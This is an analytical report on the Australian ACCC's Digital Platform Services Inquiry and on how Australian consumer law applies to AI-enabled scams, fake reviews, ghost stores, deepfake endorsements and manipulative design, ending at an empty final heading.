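# The ACCC's Digital Platform Services Inquiry and AI-enabled scams, fake reviews, deepfakes and manipulative design

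## The inquiry and the platform duties it proposed in 2022

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) is the national regulator that enforces competition and consumer law, both of which are set out in the Competition and Consumer Act 2010. The consumer law in the Act is called the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) and applies to businesses in every industry. It bans misleading or deceptive conduct, unconscionable conduct and unfair terms in standard contracts, and it gives buyers guarantees, such as that goods are of acceptable quality. State and territory fair trading offices also enforce the ACL.

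The ACCC began studying digital platforms in 2017 and finished its first inquiry into them in July 2019. On 10 February 2020 the Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, directed it to run another, the five-year Digital Platform Services Inquiry. According to the ACCC's *Digital platform services inquiry 2020-25 reports* page, the direction covered search engines, social media, private messaging, content aggregators, media referral services, online marketplaces, the advertising that platforms sell, and the data practices of platforms and data brokers. The ACCC reported to the government every six months, producing ten reports, most of them on a single service or market.

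The direction was made under section 95H of the Act, according to Australian Competition Law's online reference page *Digital platform services inquiry*. In an inquiry under that part of the Act, the ACCC can demand information and documents from companies but cannot make rules, so anything it proposed would need legislation.

The inquiry made its main consumer proposals in its fifth report, on regulatory reform, which was dated September 2022 and published on 11 November that year. The report drew together what the ACCC had learned since 2017. The ACCC had published a discussion paper in February 2022, held two roundtables in June and received more than 90 submissions.

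### The harms and the evidence for them

A scam is a deception meant to get someone's money or personal information. *The ACCC's Ongoing Digital Platforms Services Inquiry* (Downes, Cameron and Hick, 2023) lists phishing, fraudulent webpages and fake social media accounts as the forms that concerned the ACCC. Fake reviews include deliberately misleading reviews and reviews that a business has secretly paid for. The ACCC also counted cases where someone withholds bad reviews so that readers see only good ones. Harmful apps may defraud their users or target children with unsuitable content. Manipulative design, which the ACCC called dark patterns, uses an interface to exploit people's biases or obstruct their choices.

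The firmest numbers are for scams. People told Scamwatch, the ACCC's public reporting service, that they had lost A$49 million through social networks and mobile apps in 2020, and A$92 million in 2021. The ACCC estimated that only 13% of victims report to Scamwatch and that one in three tell nobody, so the true losses were probably much larger. Dividing the 2021 figure by the reporting rate gives about A$700 million, but that assumes victims who don't report lose as much as those who do, which seems unlikely. Platform scams were a small share of all scam losses, as a Senate committee later noted in the Parliament of Australia's *Consumer harms* chapter, though a growing one. Platforms mattered to the ACCC partly because scams typically started there. A scammer would find the victim on a platform, move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app, and take the money through a bank or a cryptocurrency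 service.

The evidence on fake reviews is weaker. The ACCC cited an estimate that 4% of online reviews are fake and that they affected A$900 million of Australian spending in 2021. It also cited a survey of 1,000 Australians in which 52% believed they had fallen for one. Trustpilot (2024), a Danish review site with an obvious interest in the matter, traced the estimate to an article by a representative of CHEQ, a company that sells protection against bots. The 4% came from review sites' own figures. Trustpilot objected that the number of reviews a site removes is a poor measure of their effect on spending, since its software removes many before anyone reads them. It also pointed out that 26% of the survey's respondents had failed to identify a fake review, which makes their reports of having been fooled hard to trust. These criticisms seem right, but counts of removed reviews also leave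 out the fakes that nobody caught, so the real share could just as well be higher than 4%.

The ACCC could already sue over much of this conduct, but it argued that suing took too long and covered too little of it. In a summary of the fifth report, *Digital platform services inquiry*, the ACCC described the harmful conduct as "widespread, entrenched, and systemic" and found that enforcing existing law had not dealt with it quickly or effectively, in Australia or overseas. It later told the Senate committee that enforcement is "necessarily retrospective" because a case begins after the harm and concerns particular instances of it. The ACCC sued Meta in 2022 over scam ads that featured prominent Australians without their consent, but the broadcasters' association Free TV Australia still complained to the committee that fake ads reappeared soon after removal.

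Victims are worse placed to sue than the regulator. Disputes with platforms are numerous, mostly involve small sums and often cross borders, so going to court rarely makes sense. Some of the conduct that troubled the ACCC probably broke no law.

### The five platform duties

The ACCC therefore wanted Parliament to impose standing duties on every firm that supplied a relevant platform service in Australia, whatever its size. Each duty addressed a failing that the ACCC had found in the platforms' processes. The fifth report also proposed competition codes, but those would bind only large platforms that the government had designated.

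Platforms had at times left scams, harmful apps and fake reviews online after people reported them. The remedy was notice-and-action, a duty to let users report harmful content and to respond promptly. The law firm Allens sets out five elements in Allens' *Consumer law reform*. A platform would have to:

- give users an easy way to report a scam, a harmful app or suspected review manipulation;
- act promptly, by removing the item or explaining why it may stay;
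- tell the person who reported it, and anyone it may have affected, what the platform did;
- share what it learned with other platforms and with government agencies, since scammers tend to move to less protected services;
- provide redress to users whom it harmed by failing in these obligations, for example by not acting within a set time after a report.

Platforms would have to verify the identity of business users (advertisers, app developers and merchants) before anything harmful appeared. A platform that sold advertising, for instance, would collect and verify an advertiser's identity documents and business details before running its ads. The ACCC hoped this would make it harder to impersonate public figures and genuine businesses. There is some reason to doubt how much verification would achieve alone, since an identity check may help to trace a culprit but does not examine what the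 culprit publishes. Apple told the Senate committee that it already made developers register under their real-world identity. Yet Meta had reported in October 2022 that it had found more than 400 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that stole Facebook logins while posing as photo editors, games and the like.

Platforms would have to make an extra check on advertisers of financial products, including crypto-assets, at least confirming that they held the appropriate licence from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator. Platforms were running poorly vetted ads that led people to investment scams, and Australians had reported losing A$99 million to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2021. This is probably the easiest of the five duties to enforce, because an advertiser either holds a licence or does not.

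The duty on reviews was lighter. A platform that showed reviews or ratings would have to disclose what it did to make sure they were legitimate, or state clearly that it did nothing. It could meet this duty without checking any reviews, though it would still have to deal with fake reviews that users reported.

Finally, platforms would have to report publicly on scams, harmful apps and fake reviews, and on what they were doing about them. Several already published transparency reports, but the ACCC considered these too vague and inconsistent for outsiders to judge the results. The regulator would decide what the reports must contain and could ask for more detail in confidence.

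The ACCC named the services that these processes should cover at a minimum:

| Service | Scams | Harmful apps | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Yes | No | Yes |
| Social media | Yes | No | Yes |
| Private messaging | Yes | No | No |
| App stores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Online retail marketplaces | Yes | No | Yes |
| Digital advertising | Yes | No | Yes |

### Complaints and the ombuds scheme

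People who lost money to a harmful app, or whose account a platform suspended without a proper explanation, often could not find anyone to complain to. The ACCC proposed minimum standards for internal dispute resolution, a company's own process for handling complaints, for all six services in the table. The consumer group ACCAN notes that the ACCC suggested ASIC's complaints guide for financial firms as a model.

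The standards were to cover accessibility, timeliness, accountability, escalation to a human and transparency. Another Allens guide, also titled *Consumer law reform*, describes what each would require. The complaints process would have to be easy to reach from a link on the website or app. Users would get a prompt acknowledgement with the next steps and a reasonable timeframe for a proper answer. That answer would explain the outcome, how the platform had applied its terms, how much it had relied on automated decision-making, and how to take the matter further. Users could escalate a dispute handled by a machine to a human representative. Platforms would publish, or at least keep, figures on how many complaints they received, how long complaints took, and how often the user won.

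Complaints still unresolved after these steps would go to a new independent ombuds scheme, like those for banking and telecommunications. The ACCC wanted the scheme to be able to compel information, make decisions that bind the platform, order compensation, and investigate and refer systemic problems. A platform that refused to take part or ignored a decision would face penalties. The ACCC left open whether the scheme should cover platforms of every size, and accepted that it would need careful design to avoid overlapping with existing avenues for redress.

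### Manipulative design and unfair trading

The ACCC proposed to address manipulative design through a general prohibition on unfair trading practices, as none of the five platform duties deals with it. The prohibition would ban unfair business conduct that existing consumer law does not clearly cover, and would apply across the economy, both online and offline.

Downes and colleagues list practices that the ACCC thought were harmful but unlikely to breach the ACL. These include subscriptions that are easy to start but hard to cancel, long contracts that users must accept in full with a single click, excessive tracking and data collection, and interfaces that hide the price or quality of alternatives. A business can do all of these without lying, so a law based largely on misleading conduct is hard to apply to them.

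The ACCC had recommended a ban on unfair trading practices before. It had also long wanted tougher rules on unfair contract terms, and in 2022 Parliament passed a law that attached penalties to them from November 2023. The Australian Treasury's *Digital Platforms* (2022) consultation paper left the unfair trading ban to a separate process run by federal, state and territory consumer ministers. So from the start, the remedy for manipulative design was handled separately from the remedies for scams and fake reviews.

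### Objections

While the ACCC was still writing its report, platforms objected that complaint handling had to work at scale, so they needed to keep settling most complaints automatically. The ACCC agreed that automation should continue, provided that it was transparent and users could escalate complaints to a person where necessary. On cost, it argued that the burden would be proportionate to a platform's size and that the duties would build on processes platforms already had.

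Most of the detailed criticism came after the fifth report was published, when Treasury asked for views between December 2022 and February 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after the report appeared. In its questions on the consumer proposals, Treasury did not mention generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. The only further harm it suggested there was the resale of event tickets.

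DIGI (2023), an industry association whose founding members include Apple, Google, Meta and TikTok, opposed notice-and-action. It argued that a legal duty would add little because its members already offered reporting tools and acted on reports. But the ACCC found that platforms had sometimes ignored reports, so a legal duty to respond would add something even where reporting tools already existed. DIGI's practical objections were more persuasive. A platform may hold only aggregate data on who saw an ad, in which case it cannot warn those people individually. And if a scammer poses as eBay in a text message, it is not obvious whether eBay should have to act on the report.

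DIGI objected most strongly to redress. It said that scams pass through many services and that the criminals behind the scams should bear ultimate responsibility. But the ACCC had proposed that platforms pay only for harm caused by their own failure to meet the duties. It would still be difficult to work out how much of a loss a platform's failure had caused, particularly once the victim had moved to another service.

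DIGI argued that manipulative designs, or dark patterns, were a privacy matter and should be dealt with in the reform of the Privacy Act that was then under way. It also asked how a dark pattern differs from a supermarket's practice of putting cheap items beside the checkout. The request for a clearer definition was reasonable. The privacy argument works for tracking and consent, but not for subscriptions that are hard to cancel, where the harm to the customer is financial.

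Trustpilot accepted notice-and-action in principle but worried about the quality of the notices. Only 16% of the reviews that consumers flagged to it in 2021 broke its rules. This is a good argument against automatic removal, but the ACCC had not asked for that. Under its proposal, a platform could keep a flagged review up and explain why. Trustpilot also wanted compulsory business verification to apply only to online marketplaces, as in the European Union's Digital Services Act.

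The proposed ombuds scheme divided the industry. DIGI supported a scheme in principle and preferred that it cover several sectors, because some complaints involve more than one company. Trustpilot thought it unnecessary for review sites, arguing that a ruling on a disputed review will always leave either the reviewer or the business unhappy. Trustpilot also pointed out what looks like a mistake in the ACCC's fifth report, which cited the Digital Services Act as an example of outside decisions that bind platforms. Under the Act's final text, the settlement bodies cannot impose a binding outcome.

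Other submissions questioned whether Australia needed new rules of this kind. Google (2023) called the existing laws world-class and warned that new rules could inadvertently discourage innovation. In *Digital Platforms Consultation on Regulatory Reform*, the business law section of the Law Council of Australia cautioned against duplicating existing laws. The government nevertheless went on to support the ACCC's recommendations in principle.

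## What the reports of 2023 to 2025 said about generative AI

The Treasurer's February 2020 list of services did not include generative AI. When ChatGPT turned generative AI into a mass consumer product in late 2022, the ACCC still had five of its ten reports to publish. The ACCC covered social media in April 2023, the platforms' expanding ecosystems in November 2023, data firms in May 2024 and search in December 2024. The final report is dated March 2025 and came out on 23 June.

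In *New competition laws needed in response to expansion of digital platforms*, a media release about its ecosystems report, the ACCC said that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were investing heavily and taking over smaller companies in areas such as generative AI and virtual reality. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, took this as further evidence that competition law needed updating.

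The ACCC was still thinking along these lines when it planned its final report and published an issues paper in July 2024. The FST trade press article *ACCC digital platforms report to investigate competition risks in AI* describes a plan to investigate competition issues in generative AI and developments overseas.

### Why the final report left most consumer questions aside

The final report has a 66-page section on generative AI, and nearly all of it is about competition. The ACCC examined who controls the chips, computing power and data that AI developers need, and whether large platforms might favour their own AI products over rivals' products. It said it had not focused on consumer protection because Treasury was then reviewing how consumer law applied to AI. The one exception was a set of survey questions about people's experience of AI. The ACCC also said consumers could still suffer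 indirectly if weak competition led to higher prices or less innovation.

The web page for the ACCC's *March 2025 final report* (2025) lists "competition and consumer issues" in generative AI among the topics, but the report covers them less fully than the listing suggests.

It made sense not to run two reviews of the same law at once. But how much harm AI is doing is a separate question from whether the law is adequate, and the ACCC was well placed to investigate that harm because it could demand information from the platforms. It might have asked how many of the scam ads they removed contained deepfakes (synthetic or altered audio, images or video that show people saying or doing things they did not). Treasury's review also can't fully explain the choice. Its consultation dates from October 2024, some months after the ACCC chose competition as its theme, although the ACCC may well have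 known it was coming.

### The risks the ACCC did describe

The final report discusses AI and consumers most directly in a few paragraphs on unfair trading. There the ACCC warned that convincing AI output could mislead people and shape their preferences, so that they no longer made an informed choice. Businesses could also combine generative AI with customer data to aim advertising and prices at people's vulnerabilities. For example, a shop that knows a customer tends to give in to deadlines could have AI write them a message about one. Some groups might get worse offers than others, or none at all.

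The ACCC took most of its warnings about what AI might do from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a joint statement by the G7 countries' competition authorities. It also wrote that evidence from overseas suggested AI-enabled harms were already "proliferating online", and gave a 2023 post by the US Federal Trade Commission as its example. The post reported that consumers had raised concerns about malicious uses of generative AI, including scams and fraud. These complaints are a reason to take the problem seriously, but they can't show how common the harm is or how fast it is growing.

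The same passage covers ranking algorithms, which long predate ChatGPT and decide the order in which a platform shows products or posts. A platform can tailor this order to a user's demographic details and past behaviour, and regulators may struggle to find out how it does so. The ACCC considered that the ACL might already prohibit false countdown timers and drip pricing (revealing extra charges late in a purchase), but that it did not explicitly cover the use of ranking algorithms to influence purchases unfairly. In the ACCC's survey, only 29% of recent marketplace users thought that marketplaces clearly explained the default order of their search results.

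The ACCC argued that any new law had to be flexible because business methods change quickly and are hard to see from outside. This was part of its case for the general ban on unfair trading practices that it had been recommending since 2019.

### Messaging and marketplaces

The final report also updates the ACCC's earlier work on several services, including private messaging, where it found AI features almost everywhere. Meta's assistant could write messages and search the web inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and Snapchat and TikTok had put chatbots among users' conversations. Meta was also testing chatbots that answer customers on a business's behalf. The ACCC worried that platforms might tie their AI products to their messaging services and so shut out competitors.

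A few pages later the ACCC discussed scams on the same services. It noted that losses reported in the second half of 2024 were higher than in the first half, and attributed this to scams becoming more sophisticated. The ACCC did not mention AI in this discussion, though AI could be part of the reason.

Over the longer term, however, total reported scam losses, combining Scamwatch with several other sources, fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.03 billion in 2024. Generative AI spread during these years without setting off an immediate surge in reported losses, but it may still have made a difference. The ACCC credited the fall to a large effort by government and industry, including its own National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in July 2023, and losses might have fallen further if scammers had not had AI. Reports of scams that began on social media barely changed,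 from 17,542 in 2023 to 17,084 in 2024.

The update on online marketplaces covers AI tools for shoppers and sellers, such as Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and an eBay tool that drafts a listing from a photograph. Fake reviews were still a problem, and 45% of surveyed marketplace users said that at least half the time they came across reviews they knew or strongly suspected were fake. This figure covers all kinds of fake reviews, and respondents may not have known whether a person or a machine wrote the ones they suspected.

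The ACCC also described a US rule of August 2024 that bans reviews attributed to people who do not exist or who never used the product. Such a rule would cover fake reviews written by AI even if it did not mention AI.

### The consumer survey

The ACCC commissioned the survey from Lonergan Research, which questioned 3,075 Australians aged 14 and over online in October and November 2024. It asked them about many digital services, including generative AI. Nearly everyone, 96%, had at least one concern about the technology. The ACCC reported these specific concerns:

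| Concern about generative AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Misuse by scammers | 65% |
| Privacy of personal information | 65% |
| Harmful or fake content | 59% |
| People relying on AI's judgement instead of human judgement | 53% |
| Accuracy of its answers | 52% |
| Lack of transparency about how it reaches results | 49% |
| Having to talk to an AI when dealing with a business | 45% |
| Bias or unfairness | 41% |

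The sample is large enough for chance to matter little, but there are other reasons for caution. Respondents apparently chose from a list, and people will often tick a worry they would not have raised themselves. Also, 35% said they didn't really know what "generative artificial intelligence" meant, and another 9% had never heard of the phrase. At least 40% of the sample must therefore have had a concern about something whose name they did not understand. Some of them probably knew the products better than the term, since 84% of respondents had heard of at least one AI tool.

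More importantly, the answers measure concern, not harm. A person can reasonably worry about scammers using AI without having encountered one, and a victim may never learn that AI was involved. The ACCC's figures on scam losses do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not, so they do not show the harm from AI-enabled scams either.

Of the respondents who had heard of an AI tool, 59% had used one in the previous six months, or about half of the whole sample. Among this group, use fell with age, from 82% of those aged 14 to 29 to 31% of those 65 and over. The most common tasks were searching for information on a topic (39%) and summarising information or advice (37%). This gives some support to the ACCC's point about persuasive output, because many people already get information from AI that they might act on.

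Of the respondents, 83% also thought companies should get their consent before using their data to train AI, a result the ACCC cited again in its AI snapshot of December 2025. And 89% thought Meta should let Australians opt out of having their public Facebook and Instagram posts used this way, as it did for users in the European Union.

The survey also found that 72% of people who had bought something on an online marketplace had encountered at least one potentially unfair practice there in the previous 12 months. In its media release, the ACCC attributed the figure to "Australian consumers surveyed", without limiting it to marketplace shoppers.

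The figure doesn't measure the use of AI, as all the practices on the list are possible without it. The practices also vary a lot in seriousness. The most common, at 42%, was marketing emails about things left in the cart or not bought, which are annoying but rarely cost money. Hidden fees at the checkout affected 21% of these shoppers, and 10% had accidentally signed up for a paid subscription. Those two numbers are better evidence of financial harm than the headline figure.

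### Time spent on Character.AI

Character.AI is an app in which users create AI characters and talk to them by text or voice. In October 2024, Australians who used the mobile app on a given day spent an average of 1 hour and 45 minutes on it, according to figures the ACCC obtained from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app activity. ChatGPT's app came second among the AI apps, at 9 minutes. The ACCC linked Character.AI's figure to reports that people were turning to AI companions for friendship, romance and counselling, and that some young people feared becoming addicted.

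The ACCC did not attribute this gap to manipulation, and the data would not support that conclusion. People open ChatGPT to get an answer and Character.AI to have a conversation, so they will spend longer on Character.AI even if nothing in its design is manipulative. A game or a video app would be a fairer comparison. The average also covers only people who opened the app that day, which gives more weight to the heaviest users, who may be few. Only 57 of the survey's respondents had used Character.AI in the previous six months, compared with 1,016 for ChatGPT.

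The figures show that users spend far more time with companion apps than with search tools, so a companion app would have more opportunity to steer its users, say towards a paid subscription or away from logging off, if it did so. To find out whether that happens, a regulator would have to examine how the characters respond when someone tries to leave, or at least ask users whether they stay longer than they mean to. The European Commission has asked consumers a similar question about digital products in general. In a 2024 review that the ACCC cited, almost a third said they spent more time or money than they had intended because of features such as autoplay and rewards for continuous use.

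### The two new recommendations

The final report repeats the four recommendations of 2022, including the platform duties and the ban on unfair trading, and adds two more. Recommendation 5 is for the ACCC to keep monitoring digital services, including emerging ones such as generative AI. The ACCC included AI because of the risks to competition and the strength of consumers' concerns in the survey. Consumers' concern seems a good enough reason to monitor a service, even if it would be a weak reason to regulate it.

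Monitoring would cover both competition and consumer issues, and the ACCC wanted the power to compel companies to supply information for it. This could fill the gap in evidence on AI-enabled harm. But monitoring would be part of the proposed digital competition regime, so a consumer safeguard would have to wait for Parliament to pass a competition law.

In Recommendation 6, the ACCC asked the government to make the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) permanent and fund it for at least five years, as part of a more coordinated approach to regulating platforms. Four regulators have formally worked together through the forum since March 2022: the ACCC, the eSafety Commissioner, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, and the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner.

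There is a good case for a permanent forum where AI is concerned, because a single deepfake ad can raise questions of consumer law, privacy and online safety. The forum had already published three working papers, on the risks of algorithms, on large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) and on models that also handle images, audio and video. DP-REG's *Joint statement ACCC Digital Platform Services Inquiry 2020-2025* noted that the other members' work had supported the ACCC's analysis in several of the inquiry's reports. But the forum exists to share information and coordinate, and making it permanent would not by itself place any duty on companies that build or use AI.

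None of the six recommendations is specific to AI, and the ACCC proposed no specific fixes for chatbots, deepfakes or AI-written reviews. In the same report, it did propose specific fixes for new consumer problems it had studied in online games. It suggested that developers disclose the odds of winning each item in a paid loot box (a purchase with random contents), show prices in real money, and add a confirmation step before a purchase.

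## How existing consumer law applies to AI scams, fake reviews and manipulation

The ACCC had left most consumer questions about AI to a Treasury review, which was published in October 2025. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) concluded that the ACL is generally well adapted to AI because its rules are broad principles that don't depend on the technology a business uses. This reading of the law is mostly convincing, since a false claim is just as unlawful when a machine writes it. But the review offered less on how a regulator or a victim can stop the person making the claim, which is usually the harder part of dealing with AI-enabled deception.

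### What Treasury found

Treasury released a discussion paper on 15 October 2024, took submissions for four weeks and held two roundtables. It checked this feedback against the legislation and past cases, and compared the ACL with consumer law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore. Most participants thought the ACL was adequate. Treasury often says it found no evidence for changing a rule, but this may mean only that nobody submitted any. It also left out the separate consumer law on financial products, even though investment scams cause the largest reported losses.

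The most important rule is section 18 of the ACL, which bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. A business can break it even when acting honestly and carefully. Some participants worried that, because AI systems "hallucinate", or produce errors that sound plausible, a small firm could be liable for a chatbot it had bought off the shelf. Treasury declined to relax the rule. In its example, a small business pays A$1,000 a month for a customer service chatbot that misleads customers. The business is liable, but it may be able to recover from the supplier, because the consumer guarantees generally cover business purchases under A$100,000. Courts have already applied the law to algorithms. In 2022 the ACCC won penalties against the travel site Trivago, whose algorithm had produced misleading results.

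The law is less certain when a business says nothing false. Silence can be misleading, but only if the customer could reasonably expect the business to disclose the information. In another of Treasury's examples, a retailer's chatbot that recommends the retailer's own appliances need not mention that a competitor sells one for less. It would need to if the retailer had let customers believe that the chatbot compared prices across all shops. Some participants pointed out that misleading conduct is easier to prove when it involves a factual error than when it influences a person's judgement, as personalised AI advertising may do.

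Treasury found that some parts of the law need clarifying. The ACL classes every product as either goods or a service, with different guarantees for each. Software counts as goods, but many AI products combine software, data and an online service, so it can be hard to tell which rules apply. This matters when a product injures someone, because manufacturers are liable for safety defects only in goods. Treasury suggested naming digital products in the definition of goods and clarifying who counts as their manufacturer. It also suggested revisiting the defence that a defect did not exist at the time of supply, since a manufacturer can introduce one later through a software update. No court has yet decided whether manufacturers' liability for safety defects extends to psychological harm, such as harm from a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

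Proof is a more practical problem. A customer who wants a repair or refund only has to show that the product failed, but someone who sues for damages must also show that the failure caused the loss. Proving that may take technical information that the company won't share. The European Commission proposed in 2022 that courts presume the causal link in some AI cases, but Treasury saw too little evidence that Australia needed this.

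Treasury also rejected calls to give the ACCC new powers, such as the eSafety Commissioner's power to order the removal of content. It argued that the ACCC can already seek injunctions and issue public warnings. This is the least persuasive part of the review, because an injunction requires a court case against someone the ACCC can identify, and a warning leaves the content online.

Before the review came out, the consumer group CHOICE had argued that Australians remained vulnerable to AI because governments had not broadened the ACL's protections, and that the ACCC needed proper resources to enforce them. CHOICE was still campaigning a year after the review, warning in *Sign the petition for safe, fair and accountable AI*, online in October 2026, of individualised pricing, dark patterns, cloned voices and chatbots that recommend illegal gambling sites. The law firm MinterEllison sided with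 Treasury, saying in *Contentious AI* that AI was accelerating familiar legal risks and that few of the risks were truly new. Both may be right, because familiar wrongdoing can still overwhelm a regulator if there is enough of it.

### The provisions that apply

The ACCC turned to the harms themselves in December 2025 with its AI snapshot, *Recent developments in artificial intelligence* (2025), which it began without a ministerial direction. The snapshot relies on desktop research, and most of its evidence comes from others. The ACCC says it is not possible to predict how much harm AI will do to consumers.

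These are the main provisions that apply to the conduct it describes:

| Provision | What it bans | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| ACL section 18 | Misleading or deceptive conduct | A generated photo of a shop that does not exist |
| ACL section 29(1)(a) | False claims about the quality or value of goods | A product picture that AI has improved |
| ACL section 29(1)(e) and (f) | False or misleading testimonials | A "customer" review that a chatbot wrote |
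| ACL section 29(1)(g) | False claims of approval or benefits | A deepfake of a doctor recommending a supplement |
| ACL section 29(1)(m) | False claims about buyers' rights | A chatbot that wrongly tells a customer they can't have a refund |
| ACL sections 20 and 21 | Unconscionable conduct | Extreme exploitation of a customer's known vulnerability |
| ASIC Act sections 12DA and 12DB | Misleading conduct over financial products and services | A fake AI trading platform |

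Regulators usually rely on section 29 as well as section 18 because courts can impose financial penalties for breaches of section 29 but not section 18.

### Product images and ghost stores

A ghost store is a website that falsely presents itself as a local business. The ACCC says these stores often use AI-generated images, such as pictures of fictional owners or shopfronts, to seem credible. Sellers can also use AI to make goods look better than they are, or to alter a photo so shoppers can't easily find the same item elsewhere for less. The ACCC does not estimate how many stores do this.

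In July 2025 the ACCC warned the public about four ghost stores: Everly Melbourne, Willow & Grace Adelaide, Sophie & Claire, and Double Bay Boutique. ICPEN, an international network of consumer regulators, published the allegations in *Consumers warned about 'ghost stores' imitating Australian businesses*. The operators allegedly claimed to be Australian businesses that were about to close and were selling high-quality clothes and shoes. The ACCC alleges they were overseas, were not closing, and drop-shipped poor-quality goods, meaning a supplier posted the items straight to the customer. In AAP's *Misleading 'ghost stores' haunting Australian consumers*, ACCC deputy chair Catriona Lowe says the conduct "preys on the empathy of consumers" who want to support local businesses.

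If the allegations are right, pretending to be a local shop that was closing down breached section 18, and lying about the quality of the clothes breached section 29 as well. It makes no difference whether a person or a machine produced the pictures.

Buyers also have a right to goods that match their description, but they may struggle to enforce it. The ACCC's *Consumers warned about ghost stores imitating Australian businesses* describes complaints that ghost stores stop answering emails or offer only a partial refund, sometimes on condition that the customer pays to ship the item to an overseas warehouse. The ACCC does not resolve individual complaints against online businesses.

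Dynamic Business reported that the ACCC had received at least 360 reports about 60 online retailers since the start of 2025. That averages six per retailer, so any one store may attract little attention. The reports don't show how much people lost, and the marketing academic Gary Mortimer wrote that nobody had yet had time to measure the cost to shoppers or to genuine fashion businesses.

The ACCC's main tool was the public warning notice. Under section 223 of the ACL, it can name a business that it reasonably suspects of breaking the law, if people are likely to suffer harm and a warning is in the public interest. A notice is quick because it doesn't need a court, but it doesn't close the site or get anyone's money back. The ACCC also asked Meta and Shopify to act. Insurance Business' *ACCC warns on rise of ghost stores in Australia* explains that many ghost stores buy ads on Facebook and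 Instagram and run on Shopify. The ACCC could not order either company to remove a store without going to court.

Suing the operators would be harder still. The Australian Treasury notes that the ACCC can now serve certain notices outside Australia, and that since 2022 it has not needed a court's permission to serve proceedings there. Both changes help only if the ACCC knows whom to serve. An operator can trade under a false name and reopen under another, and an Australian penalty has little effect on someone with no assets in the country. In 2022 the ACCC proposed identity checks on advertisers, which might at least have given it a name to start with.

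### Fake reviews

Generative AI removes most of the effort of writing fake reviews and may make them more believable. The ACCC cites research by Meng and colleagues in which neither people nor AI systems could tell AI-written product reviews from real ones. Reading the text is therefore becoming a poor way to catch a fake. Platforms have other clues, such as whether the reviewer bought the product and how many reviews arrived at once, but shoppers mostly cannot see these.

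The ACCC also cites Xylogiannopoulos and colleagues, who studied reviews that ChatGPT had paraphrased. A paraphrase keeps the sentiment of the original and reads much like human writing, so software that looks for unusual language may miss it. Amazon and Google Chrome now use AI to summarise reviews. This could make fakes even harder to spot, because shoppers who read only the summary don't see the individual reviews that might have looked suspicious.

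The snapshot's clearest real example is from Singapore, where the regulator took action against Quantum Globe in July 2025. The company admitted using ChatGPT to write reviews of its car detailing firm and submitting them with customers' information, without the customers' knowledge or consent.

Under the ACL, a review falsely presented as a customer's is a false testimonial, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But the ACL does not require platforms to look for fake reviews. In Britain, Google and Amazon signed undertakings in 2025 to improve how they deal with fake reviews and to penalise businesses that use them to boost their ratings. The ACCC can accept undertakings too, but it would probably first need grounds to think the platform itself had broken the law.

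### Manipulative design

AI could let a business adapt its manipulation to each customer, which the ACCC calls hypernudging. A hypernudge changes as a person browses, using data on what has worked on them before, whereas an ordinary nudge, such as a pre-ticked box, is the same for everyone. The ACCC thinks hypernudging could be more effective than older methods and could harm vulnerable people most. It bases this on expert opinion, including a European Commission staff review and a book on deceptive design, and cites no measurement of how well hypernudges work or how many businesses use them.

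The ACL does cover manipulative designs that give consumers false information. In September 2026, the ACCC penalised two retailers, James Lane and Vuly, for sales that ran past their end dates (Rijo, 2026, *ACCC fines James Lane and Vuly $59,400*). Vuly's countdown timer had restarted twice. The ACCC then began a sweep for false timers, misleading testimonials and false claims of low stock, checking emails and social media for the first time (Kelly, 2026, *ACCC targets Black Friday emails, socials*). Neither action was about AI, but the same rules would apply if AI had set the timers.

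Withholding an option can also be unlawful. In October 2025 the ACCC sued Microsoft for allegedly telling about 2.7 million subscribers that they had to accept its AI assistant, Copilot, at a higher price or cancel. The Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year. The ACCC alleges that this was misleading because Microsoft didn't mention that subscribers could keep their old features at the old price. Microsoft is not accused of using AI to mislead subscribers, but a court could apply the same reasoning to a company whose chatbot hid a cheaper plan.

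The ACL is weakest where a business manipulates people without misleading them. Suppose a shop uses software to work out that a customer buys impulsively late at night, and sends them a genuine offer at that hour. The offer isn't misleading, so section 18 probably doesn't apply. A court might call the practice unconscionable, but only if it fell far short of accepted standards, and the customer would have to find out about it first. The ban on unfair trading practices is meant for such cases and takes effect in July 2027, according to AAP's *Consumer watchdog bares teeth at dodgy digital sellers*.

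### Scams and deepfake endorsements

AI makes scams cheaper to produce and harder to spot. The ACCC cites Microsoft as saying that scammers can now build a fake online shop in minutes rather than days or weeks. It also describes WhatsApp, Telegram and Viber groups in which the apparent investment expert is a bot, and scammers who use ChatGPT to translate their messages and reach more people.

People reported almost A$260 million in losses to Scamwatch in the first nine months of 2025, about half of it from investment scams. The ACCC says AI "likely contributed", which is a reasonable guess.

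Its most detailed evidence is a single website captured in November 2025. The site imitated an Australian news outlet and claimed that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had launched an AI-driven investment platform. It asked for at least A$400 and said free registration would end that day. The positive comments underneath were probably AI-generated. The site also used cloaking, which changes a site's content according to the viewer's device and location, so some visitors saw a different page with no sign of a scam. A moderator who checks the link may therefore find nothing wrong.

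Deepfakes can make people the public trusts appear to endorse a product. Deepfake videos on Meta's platforms showed the physician and journalist Norman Swan, and celebrities such as Adele, promoting unproven health products, with links to sites that sold them. A buyer who takes such a product instead of proper treatment risks their health as well as their money.

Such a video plainly breaches section 29, because the endorsement is invented and the health benefits probably are too. For a financial product, the equivalent rules are in the ASIC Act. Treasury's finding that the law can adapt to AI is correct here but doesn't help much, because scammers already know they are breaking the law. Victims can rarely find the scammers, but they can much more easily find the platform that carried the ad.

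### When a platform is liable

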